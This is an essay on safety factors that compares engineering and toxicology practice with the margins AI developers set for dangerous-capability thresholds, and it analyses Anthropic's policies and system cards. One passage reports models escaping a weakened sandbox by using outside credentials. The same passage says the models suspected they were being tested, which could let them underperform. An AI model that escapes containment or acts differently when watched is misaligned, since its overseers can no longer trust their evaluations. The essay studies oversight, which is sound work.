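Each spread is a standard deviation divided by the average, and a higher index means a safer structure. If average strength is 1.5 times average load, the numerator is 0.41. The index is then about 4.1 if the combined spread in the denominator is 0.1, and about 1.4 if it is 0.3. If the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, the chance of failure is about 1 in 40,000 in the first case and 1 in 11 in the second, although both structures have a factor of 1.5.

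The same reasoning applies to AI tests. An overall factor of 10 gives much more protection when several skilled teams have tested a model at length than when one team has tested it for a week. A careful panel would adjust its factor for this, but it can't if the overall factor is fixed.

Engineers deal with the problem by giving each source of uncertainty its own factor. The rule becomes:

*strength factor × strength ≥ load factor 1 × load 1 + load factor 2 × load 2 + …*

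The strength factor is usually below 1 and the load factors are usually above 1. Engineers can predict the dead load (the weight of the building itself) better than the live load (from people, furniture and other contents), so they multiply the live load by a larger factor. They also use a lower strength factor where theory predicts strength less accurately. The steel rules that Galambos described used strength factors of 0.85 for beams and 0.75 for columns.

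Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, shows a simple way to derive such factors from a target reliability index. For strength, an engineer starts with a cautious value that most samples of the material exceed. The engineer then calculates a lower value, which the design may rely on:

*cautious value = average × (1 − 1.64 × spread)*

*design value = average × (1 − sensitivity × target index × spread)*

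The partial factor is the cautious value divided by the design value. The sensitivity measures how much this quantity contributes to the risk of failure. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a target index of 3.8 (the standard European target for a 50-year life), a spread of 10% gives a factor of 1.20, and a spread of 20% gives 1.71.

To size an allowance this way, an AI developer would need to know the typical shortfall, how much it varies from model to model, and what chance of missing a danger is acceptable. The developer could estimate the first two by retesting older models with newer methods and recording how much more the models could do. The third is a choice about risk, and none of the company rules described above includes a number for it.

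### The steel calculation

The American rules for steel buildings, published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), split the total safety margin into separate factors. Engineers multiply dead load by 1.2 and live load by 1.6, and they multiply strength by 0.9 for a steel member that might yield under tension. Duncan, Fenves and Iwankiw (2006), in *Determination of Allowable Strength Design Safety Factors in the 2005 AISC Specification*, explain how to convert these factors back into a single safety factor.

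Take a building whose live load is three times its dead load. If the dead load is 1 unit, the live load is 3, and the factored load is 1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 3 = 6. The actual load is 4 units, so the average load factor is 6 / 4 = 1.5. Dividing by the strength factor gives

*1.5 / 0.9 = 1.67,*

which is the global factor that the older method had used. At other ratios of live to dead load, the same three factors give a different total:

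| Live load ÷ dead load | Average load factor | Equivalent global factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 1.70 |

A building that carries mostly its own weight therefore needs less strength than under the old rule, and one with a heavy live load needs slightly more. The difference from a fixed 1.67 is about 11% in the first row and 2% in the last.

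The rules match at a ratio of 3 because the committee that wrote the first edition of the new rules, in 1986, deliberately calibrated them to the 1978 rules at that ratio, as Duncan and colleagues explain. This matters because many floors have a lower ratio. In an example Galambos worked through, the live load was about half the dead load. A designer who preferred the old level of safety for such floors could see exactly which factor to question. *Calibration of Current Factors in LRFD for Steel* (1994), an independent review of the strength factors, considered how a larger dead-load factor would affect design.

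The factors also changed as the work went on. In a paper based on a 1977 conference talk, Pinkham and Hansell gave a version that multiplied dead load by 1.1 and live load by 1.4, then multiplied the total by a further 1.1. It used average loads, while the later rules use the loads specified in the code. By 1981 the factors were 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load. The strength factor for beams rose from 0.85 in the 1981 draft to 0.90 in the 2005 rules.

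Engineers could size the factors from data because they had a lot of it. For one type of beam, Galambos drew on 41 tests, in which beams were on average 6% stronger than theory predicted, with a spread of 7%. The strength of the steel had a spread of 10%, and the dimensions had a spread of 5%. The three spreads combine to a total of √(0.07² + 0.10² + 0.05²), or 13%. The separate figures let an engineer see that halving the variation in dimensions would only lower the total to 12.5%, while halving the variation in the steel would lower it to 10%. Galambos admits that the values involve some judgment and calls them the best that experienced people could do with the available information.

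Splitting the factor does not always change the design. Galambos designed a two-span beam twice, once with a 1978 method that multiplied all loads by 1.7 and once with the new partial factors. Both methods gave the same steel section and the same reliability index, 3.5. Partial factors make safety more even across many different structures, which an engineer looking at one ordinary beam might not notice.

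### A total that came from experience

The engineers who wrote the steel rules based the overall level of safety on decades of buildings that had stayed up, rather than on first principles, and used calculations to distribute it among the parts. Researchers calculated the reliability index of structures designed under existing codes, in steel, concrete, timber and other materials. The results varied considerably, but the most common values were about 3.0 for ordinary loads and 2.5 when wind was included. Galambos reports that the committee responsible for loads adopted these values as its targets. It then chose factors that would reproduce them.

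This supports itemised margins because engineers improved a working system by dividing its total more sensibly. But it also counts against them, because the engineers already had a total they trusted and AI developers do not. Developers have no long record of models released with a factor of 6 or 10, with known results, against which to check that their allowances multiply to a safe total.

The engineers' total also included safety that none of the listed factors accounted for. *Hidden safety in structural design codes* (Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub, 2022) points out that engineers often use simple models that overestimate loads or underestimate strength. Because code writers aimed to match the safety of the previous code, this unlisted caution stayed in the total. It can disappear when an engineer switches to a more accurate model, of wind for example, even if every listed factor stays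 the same. The more accurate model also reduces uncertainty, so the structure may end up more or less safe than before. An AI developer who copied the list of factors could not count on getting the hidden caution as well.

Supporters of itemised margins reply that a first guess can be corrected if someone has written it down. For example, Anthropic's policy specified a 6x buffer, so the company could compare its tests with that figure and report that in one domain it had not explicitly designed them to provide that margin. A similar objection is that computed buffers give false assurance because they look more rigorous than they are. Mehta answers it by treating the measures as something to calibrate and, if necessary, refute through trials.

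Developers can also correct some allowances without waiting for a disaster. If a developer allowed 1.5 for elicitation last year, it can retest last year's model with this year's methods. If the model now completes tasks three times as long, some of the gain may come from techniques that didn't exist then, and the rest shows that 1.5 was too low. Retesting works less well for dangers that appear only in the most capable models because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, there may be few generations of models before the dangerous ones arrive, and so little time to build a track record. On balance, the reply is good for elicitation and enhancement, where old models can provide data, and weaker for sudden growth.

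Steel designers can still use the single factor. The 2005 rules set the two methods side by side, and the 2022 edition still permits both, according to Steel Calculator, a design reference site. The single factor varies with the kind of failure: for example, it is 1.50 for some cases of bolt slip, 1.67 for yielding and 2.00 for rupture. It is the same for dead and live loads, which keeps the calculation simple. But each of these numbers was calculated for the 2005 rules by dividing 1.5 by the matching strength factor, so an engineer who uses the single-factor method today relies on a total that others worked out from the parts.

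## The case for one overall judgment

A steel designer can use a single factor because other engineers worked out its parts first. Nobody has done that work for AI models, so the case for an overall margin has to rest on something else. Its defenders can argue in four steps:

- A margin must cover some sources of error that nobody can meaningfully size.
- A developer who has to give every source a size will either invent numbers for these or leave them out.
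- Experts can still weigh such sources, together with measurements that have no unit in common.
- The developer should therefore set the margin as a whole, and defend it as a whole.

Philosophers of engineering have argued for much of the first half of this chain, though in a different dispute. The second half describes fairly well how Anthropic has worked since rewriting its policy in February 2026, although the company has not argued for it in these terms.

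### Dangers that nobody can size

Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as at a roulette table, and of uncertainty when they don't. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, argues that engineers always face some uncertainty, and that safety factors exist partly to deal with it. He lists five things that these factors guard against:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw;
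- materials worse than the designer foresaw;
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails;
- ways of failing that nobody knows about;
- human error, for example in the design.

Statistics give limited help with loads and materials. Engineers often have too few test results to tell which of two standard probability curves describes a material. The curves give similar probabilities for ordinary samples but can give very different ones for the exceptionally weak samples that cause collapses. The other items on the list are mistakes in the theory or in its use. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

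Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat. An analyst calculates that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life saved, and recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the result would be disastrous.

Multiplying allowances together is a calculation of the same kind. In the invented example, the panel that demanded a factor of 10 may have thought none of the developer's four allowances was too low, but doubted that a product of four estimates deserved so much trust.

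AI testers already see evidence whose effect is hard to quantify. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain a model. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

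The model's suspicion that it was being tested might explain anywhere from none to most of the fall from 21% to 3.1%. The test measures behaviour, not capability, but a model that suspects a test could also hold back on a capability test. A developer who had to state an allowance for this could justify 1.3 about as well as 3.

The other temptation is to leave such things out. Hansson warns that as engineers rely more on calculated probabilities, they may consider only the dangers for which they have calculated one. The structural engineers Thorburn and MacArthur made a similar complaint about partial factors when European codes began to depend on them. They thought that adjusting these factors affects a structure's cost and how well it serves its users, while the greatest risk to the public comes from gross errors in design or construction. A single global factor would not prevent gross errors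 either, so their complaint is about what engineers focus on.

### What the engineering argument supports

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) compare safety factors with probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the probability of failure and size their safety measures accordingly. Hansson was not arguing against splitting safety factors into parts. The two find probabilistic assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and evaluating the effect of a safety measure, but in most applications uncertainty keeps it from giving an objective probability of failure. They conclude that the two methods complement each other, and that safety factors are indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability.

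Partial factors are safety factors too, so this conclusion does not favour one total over several parts. Hansson himself notes that engineers may use one factor against permanent deformation and another against fatigue. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, take partial factors as one of their main examples of a safety-factor rule. The other comes from toxicology, where scientists estimate a safe dose for people from a dose that had no observed ill effect on animals:

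*safe dose = harmless animal dose / (species × sensitive people × length of study × gaps in data × modifying factor)*

Toxicologists itemise their safety margin but leave room in it for judgment. They commonly use a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people, and another 10 for people who are unusually sensitive. The factor for gaps in the data runs from 1 to 100. Experts also set a modifying factor by judgment, normally below 10, to cover further considerations.

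Hansson's argument does count against a list on which every allowance must come from data. Such a list would have no entry for errors in the theory behind the tests, and a developer who treated the product of its allowances as final would have no protection against those errors. Hansson holds that probability calculations can often support an engineer's ethically responsible judgment but can never replace it. His argument doesn't settle whether people should apply their judgment to the total or to one more item on the list.

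The move to an overall margin therefore needs further justification. A developer that cannot size one source of error need not stop sizing the others. A critic can also ask how a panel could size the overall error if it cannot size the individual sources.

Clausen and Cantwell give a partial answer. People sometimes have to decide whether a dose or a building is safe before they know enough to do so properly, so they can only make an educated guess. Through long use, people have come to trust some of these guesses. For example, the rule of staying three seconds behind the car in front accounts for reaction times and braking distances without drivers having to calculate them. Engineers have likewise adjusted some safety factors over many years in response to events and new research, and people have sometimes forgotten the reasons for the values. A panel judging an AI model has no such history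 to support its factor of 10.

Clausen and Cantwell also show that a conventional factor can be less cautious than it looks. In their fictional example, the highest dose that does not blind rats is estimated at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but could be as low as 2. People could be up to 13 times as sensitive as rats. Dividing 4 by the usual factor of 10 gives a "safe" dose of 0.4 milligrams per kilogram, while dividing 2 by 13, the cautious ends of the two ranges, gives about 0.15. Filling a list with customary numbers is therefore a mistake, and a panel that picks 10 because it sounds ample makes the same one.

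### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

A better reason for making one overall judgment is that different kinds of evidence are hard to combine, a problem Anthropic has faced in practice. When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic reported that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but staff were very unsure whether they had passed it, and the science of evaluation could not settle the question.

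Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as an example. Its models know enough biology to pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, since a person needs more than knowledge to make a weapon. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

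An itemised margin is of little use in this situation. Once a model passes nearly every quick test, multiplying its score by 1.5 adds no information. A laboratory result for an older model would need an allowance for everything that has changed since, and nobody has defined a scale for that allowance. Anthropic instead used what was in effect an unquantified overall margin when it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that the models needed them.

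The company then moved its main effort from deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold to describing the risk as a whole. In its periodic Risk Reports, it explains how its models' capabilities relate to the ways they might cause harm and to the safeguards in place, and assesses the overall level of risk.

Anthropic gave two other reasons for the rewrite: the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety, and one company might be unable to put the safeguards at the higher levels in place alone. Neither reason concerns whether a margin should be itemised. The rewrite is therefore good evidence that fixed thresholds were hard to apply, but weak evidence about itemised margins, which the company had never fully tried.

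GovAI's analysts highlight another of Anthropic's justifications, which is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, a Risk Report blocks nothing, whatever its findings. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, sees this as an advantage because the report's writers have less reason to slant the findings. This argument favours honest reporting but accepts a weaker constraint on the company.

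### Who decides that an argument is strong

Under the new policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have guarded against each main danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that maximum flexibility requires maximum trust, since Anthropic both promises a good argument and decides what counts as one. He thinks a company can always convince itself if it wants to badly enough. For outsiders, the purpose of the old levels was to force the company either to keep its word when doing so went against its interests or to admit that it had not.

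Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage convinced Mowshowitz, and he does not claim that the company's judgments are usually wrong. But he worries that Anthropic will keep finding its own arguments strong after he no longer does. He trusts other developers even less to grade themselves.

One reply, which Mowshowitz calls fair, is that the alternative may be a government that can veto releases arbitrarily and could use that power as leverage for other purposes. Another comes from GovAI's analysts, who reacted badly to the rewrite at first but grew more favourable because they prefer a company that is open about its constraints to one that leaves in place commitments it won't follow. But they also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Independent review of a Risk Report is compulsory only under narrow conditions,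 so for now the company is "grading its own homework". Anthropic says it is piloting outside review, in which experts see a report with few or no redactions and publish their criticism.

These replies address the suspicion of bad faith better than the problem of discretion, because a company can publish honest reasons and still be the only party that decides whether those reasons are good enough.

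Discretion can also widen a margin. In November 2026, HuffPost Greece reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its protection against theft and its alignment standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as precautionary and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Anthropic itself judged that the delay was needed, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

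### How Anthropic argued the case for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, describing the model's tests and safeguards. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed CB-2, a threshold concerning novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit.

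Anthropic explained how it makes such decisions in the *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. It draws on four kinds of evidence:

- automated tests;
- trials of how much the model helps people with a task;
- attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour;
- assessments by other organisations.

Staff usually test several versions of a model during training and base the final determination on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. They may skip the most laborious studies for a model that does not advance the frontier.

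They do not combine this evidence by formula. In Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as the company's stronger model, Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. A rule based on test scores alone would not have ranked Mythos 5 higher, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was more capable in this field and that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's argument for Opus 5.5 was mainly a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The company wrote that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in that model. A defender of overall judgment can make a good case for this reasoning. If a plan needs ten skills and the model lacks one, better performance on the other nine may bring it little closer to success, and an average score would hide this.

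On automated research, Anthropic judged that the model was still far from being able to replace its scientists and engineers. Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and outside testing was consistent with this. On cyberattacks, it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The card's summary does not give the size of this margin.

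In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that input from outside testers contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, not the testers, then decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 by comparison with Mythos 5.1, so its verdict is only as firm as the earlier one, which it held "with some uncertainty". It had already called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Each decision may have been right, but small steps can add up unnoticed if developers compare every model with the last one. For example, five successive gains of 15% double a capability.

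Mythos 5.2, released in November, shows both the value of judgment and this weakness. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of a trial in which people used the model on difficult biological tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In 27 of 32 responses across two scenarios, participants said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Days saved, a feasibility score and poor judgment of novelty have no obvious common unit.

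Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2 and thinks Anthropic's decisions are good most of the time. But he calls them "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have led to the opposite verdict.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about automated research. A few days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in capability to the released one. If METR's figure measures the same thing as the doubling mentioned in the Opus 5.5 card, multiplying it by a safety margin of only 1.1 would give 2.09, which is more than double. Anthropic may have good reasons to discount the estimate, but without a stated margin, readers cannot tell how close to a doubling an estimate would have to come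 before the company treated it as reached.

### Reasons, dissent and a way to be wrong

Defenders of overall judgment can answer part of this criticism by setting out their reasons so that others can examine them. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* presents its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, some with several supporting claims, and grades many of them in words such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One claim is that the company has thought of the relevant threats well enough. The report also lists limitations, for example that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Critics can challenge a particular claim, much as they could challenge a particular allowance, but they cannot work out how much the overall verdict should change if they succeed.

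The overall judgment does sometimes change. In that report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Incidents like these would have been hard to turn into a multiplier, but Anthropic could take them into account immediately in an overall judgment. However, nobody outside the company knows how large that increase is.

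A published verdict can also hide disagreement. The August report includes a review of the assessment, written by the company's own model, Claude. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recorded that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's view of the risk reassures readers about current models, but its doubts about the methodology matter more for later ones, when the same method may have to detect a risk that is no longer low. Neither review reveals whether anyone involved in the decision wanted a wider margin. A panel could publish such a dissent, with the reasons for it, without specifying the size of any allowance.

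Finally, there needs to be some result that would show a judgment to be mistaken. Anthropic began to do this in its first Risk Report, which reviewed its earlier development and deployment decisions and described circumstances that would cast doubt on its sabotage risk assessment. But such criteria help only if they stay fixed. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold from significantly helping attackers to replacing scarce human expertise. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and notes that the policy described the change as a revision while the system card described it as a clarification. In a passage of the card that ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic says that the change clarified what it had always meant and that its earlier arguments would hold under either wording.

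A panel could avoid that dispute by writing down before the tests what result would change its mind. For novel weapons, this might be a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from any team. The threshold would be rough, and the panel could still refuse to clear a model that scored lower. But if a team reached 6, the panel would have to treat the model as dangerous or explain publicly why it had chosen the wrong threshold.

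## Does splitting the margin give a better estimate?

A panel that writes down in advance what would change its mind still needs a sensible number, and so does a developer filling in a list of allowances. Critics of itemised margins suspect that multiplying several guesses gives a total that looks precise but is no better than a single guess. Whether they are right depends on how errors in the parts combine and whether people estimate the parts better than the whole. Psychologists have tested the second point on ordinary quantities, and a few measurements of AI models are relevant to both.

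### How errors in the parts combine

The developer in the invented example multiplied four allowances to get 7.8. Suppose each allowance is a best guess that is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, so that about two times in three the true value lies between the guess divided by 1.5 and the guess multiplied by 1.5. If the errors are independent, a guess that is too high will often offset one that is too low, and on a logarithmic scale the four errors combine to √4, or 2, times the size of one. The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, which gives a range of about 3.5 to 17.6.

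If the errors all move together, nothing offsets anything. The total is then uncertain by a factor of 1.5⁴, which is about 5.1, and runs from about 1.5 to 39. For cases in between, with *r* as the correlation between any two errors, the formula is:

*log(uncertainty of total) = log(1.5) × √(4 + 12r)*

| Correlation between errors | Total uncertain by a factor of | Range around 7.8 |
|---|---|---|
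| 0 | 2.3 | 3.5 to 17.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 to 24 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 to 28 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 1.5 to 39 |

The developer cleared the model because 7.8 is less than 10, the factor at which a score of 4 hours reaches the 40-hour threshold. But if 7.8 is only a middle estimate, the true factor has a 38% chance of being above 10 when the errors are independent, and a 44% chance when they move together. So the critics have a good case against a list that shows only 7.8.

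The case against splitting itself is weaker, because a panel's overall factor is uncertain too. If the panel's judgment is typically off by a factor of 3, the itemised list gives the better estimate as long as the correlation between the errors in its items is below about 0.28, and the panel does better above that.

Errors in a list of allowances could easily be correlated. If one team sets all four and wrongly believes that AI progress is slowing, it will probably set both the growth and the enhancement allowances too low. Other errors may offset each other. If testers missed a technique that already exists, the elicitation shortfall is larger than they thought, but later users have one fewer improvement to discover. Nobody seems to have measured these correlations for AI models, so a developer can't look up which row of the table applies.

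Good data on some allowances also can't make up for ignorance about another. Suppose the growth allowance is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the other three by 1.5, all independently. The total is uncertain by a factor of about 3.7, and would still be uncertain by a factor of 3 if the developer learned the other three exactly. Splitting the margin shows where research would help most, but the total remains about as uncertain as its most uncertain part until somebody does that research.

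### When every part is cautious

A developer may respond to this uncertainty by setting each allowance high, but this can make the total margin larger than intended. Suppose it sets each of four equal and independent allowances at its 95th percentile, so that each has a 1 in 20 chance of being too small. The total is too small only if several fall short together or one falls very far short, so it is near the 99.95th percentile. The chance of an inadequate margin is then about 1 in 2,000, rather than the 1 in 20 the developer wanted.

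In the example, this policy would multiply each allowance by 1.95 and raise the total from 7.8 to about 112, so only a model that scored below 21 minutes would pass. A developer who wanted 95% confidence in the total would need a total factor of about 30, and any model that scored below 81 minutes would pass. The developer could reach that total by setting each allowance at about its 79th percentile. Structural engineers make the same correction with the sensitivity term in the formula for partial factors described earlier. For four equal and independent sources, that term would be 0.5.

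The correction is safe only if the errors are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, a developer who wants 95% confidence needs the full factor of 112. Nobody knows the actual correlation, so the same four allowances could be exactly right or nearly four times too cautious.

Toxicologists ran into this problem when they multiplied their customary factors of 10. In *A Probabilistic Framework for the Reference Dose (Probabilistic RfD)*, Swartout, Price and colleagues (1998) proposed treating the factors as probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. If each factor on its own is an upper bound, an analyst can use the distributions to find a comparable upper bound for a combination of factors.

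Gaylor and Kodell (2000), in *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses*, put numbers on this. They used databases that show how much the true ratios vary from one chemical to another. The four ratios they considered were between animals and people, between average and sensitive people, between short and long exposure, and between the lowest harmful dose and the highest harmless one. Each roughly followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Treating the factors as independent, they suggested a "Rule of 3s", which gives totals above the estimated 95th percentile:

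| Number of factors needed | Multiplying tens | Rule of 3s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 900 |

By this rule, a single factor of 10 is not cautious enough, and multiplying four of them together is more than ten times too cautious. Gaylor and Kodell also allow a further factor for inadequate data or other remaining uncertainty, so they don't claim that their four distributions cover everything.

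The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a simpler limit on the total. According to a page published by FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, EPA typically applies a factor of 10 or 3 for each type of uncertainty, and the combined adjustment ranges from 10 to 3,000. The upper end works as a cap. It equals three factors of 10 and one of 3, whereas four factors of 10 would give 10,000. The cap is still more than three times the 900 that Gaylor and Kodell suggest for four factors.

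An AI developer could quickly copy the cap, but it would lack the evidence needed to decide where to set it. Toxicologists can compare the first estimate with a better one for many chemicals. An AI developer would have to retest many older models to collect such pairs of estimates.

The total also depends on the number of rows in the list. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites several writers who argue that multiplying the probabilities of many necessary steps makes an event look too unlikely. Multiplying allowances has the opposite effect, because each one above 1 makes the margin larger. A developer might replace its allowance of 2 for post-release enhancement with separate allowances for prompting, tools and fine-tuning. If it sets each at 1.5, the total for enhancement rises to about 3.4, even though the developer has learned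 nothing new.

All of these calculations assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which makes very large errors rare. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) studied a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that very large errors appear to be much more common than in a bell curve. If that holds for allowances, a single bad one could put the total beyond any range given above. Cooke also shows by simulation that averages of such forecasts may never settle as more are added, because extreme values keep disrupting them. A panel that averages its members' preferred factors therefore can't rely on the average to remove their mistakes.

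### Experiments on people's estimates

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested whether people estimate a quantity better by splitting it into factors and multiplying them. It randomly assigned 280 people, recruited through a university newspaper, to estimate quantities either as a whole or in parts. The table gives the typical error for each of the ten quantities as a ratio, so an error of 2 means that a typical answer was twice or half the true value.

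| Quantity | Error when estimated as a whole | Error when split |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
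| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the last six quantities, which are in the millions or billions, but the gain was statistically significant for only three. It made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. To estimate immigration, for example, people had to estimate the US population as one of the parts, and their median answer was wrong by almost a factor of 2. Their answers for each part varied as widely as other people's answers for the whole, so the parts were no easier to estimate.

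MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't have a strong positive correlation. They recommend estimating the whole directly when these conditions fail. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), gives similar advice and warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

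Splitting may help with a safety margin even though 7.8 is a small number and people estimated small quantities better whole. Large numbers caused trouble because people had no feeling for them, and few people have a feeling for a sixfold increase in effective compute. The 2001 review also recommends splitting quantities in an unfamiliar metric. But it matters more whether the parts are easier to estimate than the whole margin. Measurement error almost certainly is, because testers can calculate much of it. Elicitation probably is for a model that testers can examine again. There is no obvious reason why the effect of the next six months of new techniques would be.

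Splitting the problem did not add to the estimators' own false sense of precision, at least in this experiment. People who estimated the whole expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% were. People who estimated the parts expected 32.6% to be, and 9.0% were. Both groups were badly overconfident, but splitting made people a little less so, perhaps because they saw how much they didn't know.

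The participants were members of the public who answered almanac questions, working alone and without data. AI testers have data and expertise, but they seldom find out the right answer. A developer could still use the pretest that MacGregor and Armstrong suggest, which checks whether 20 people's estimates of the parts, and of the recombined total, agree more closely than their estimates of the whole. If a developer's experts disagreed more about the four allowances than about a single factor, that would be a reason to keep the single factor. The test is imperfect because experts who agree can all be wrong.

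Other researchers have studied a kind of splitting in which the parts are averaged, not multiplied. To estimate the probability of an event, a person picks something that might affect it, judges the probability with and without it, and weights the two answers. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a powerful new tool will appear before the next assessment. An expert thinks a model has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold with the tool and a 10% chance without it:

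*0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%*

Random errors shrink in such a sum. If the 50% and the 10% each have an independent random error of 5 points, and the 30% is right, the total has an error of about 4. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer derived a formula for the random error in a recombined probability, given the properties of its parts, and compared it with the error of a direct judgment. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* tested the averaging method on graduate business students with 32 general-knowledge questions. When the students used the method, they answered more accurately, and more consistently when asked again, than when they judged the probabilities directly.

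This is good evidence for splitting a forecast by scenario, which a developer or a panel could do when estimating the chance that a model will cross a threshold. The evidence doesn't apply to a product of allowances, where errors accumulate instead of averaging out. Reducing random error also doesn't correct a bias that affects every part.

A cautious developer also needs a figure that the truth will rarely exceed, not just a best guess. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, came closer to this need by asking people for five points on a probability distribution for each quantity, either directly or for its components. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants found the components easier to estimate than the whole. A similar trial with AI testers would show whether their 95th percentiles were any better for the parts than for the total.

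The experiment that most resembles a list of allowances comes from business forecasting. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which describes forecasters predicting a series of figures disturbed by several special events at once. They did better when they had to estimate each event's effect separately rather than the combined effect. But the review found surprisingly few tests of splitting against a control group. It also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra judgments tire people.

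A fixed rule or a panel of experts can combine the estimates of the parts. In a 2000 meta-analysis, Grove and colleagues compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of fixed rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were substantially better in only a few of the studies. This favours multiplying the allowances together over letting a panel adjust the result by feel. However, researchers could check those rules against outcomes for many patients or students, and AI developers have no such record.

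### What testers can measure in AI models

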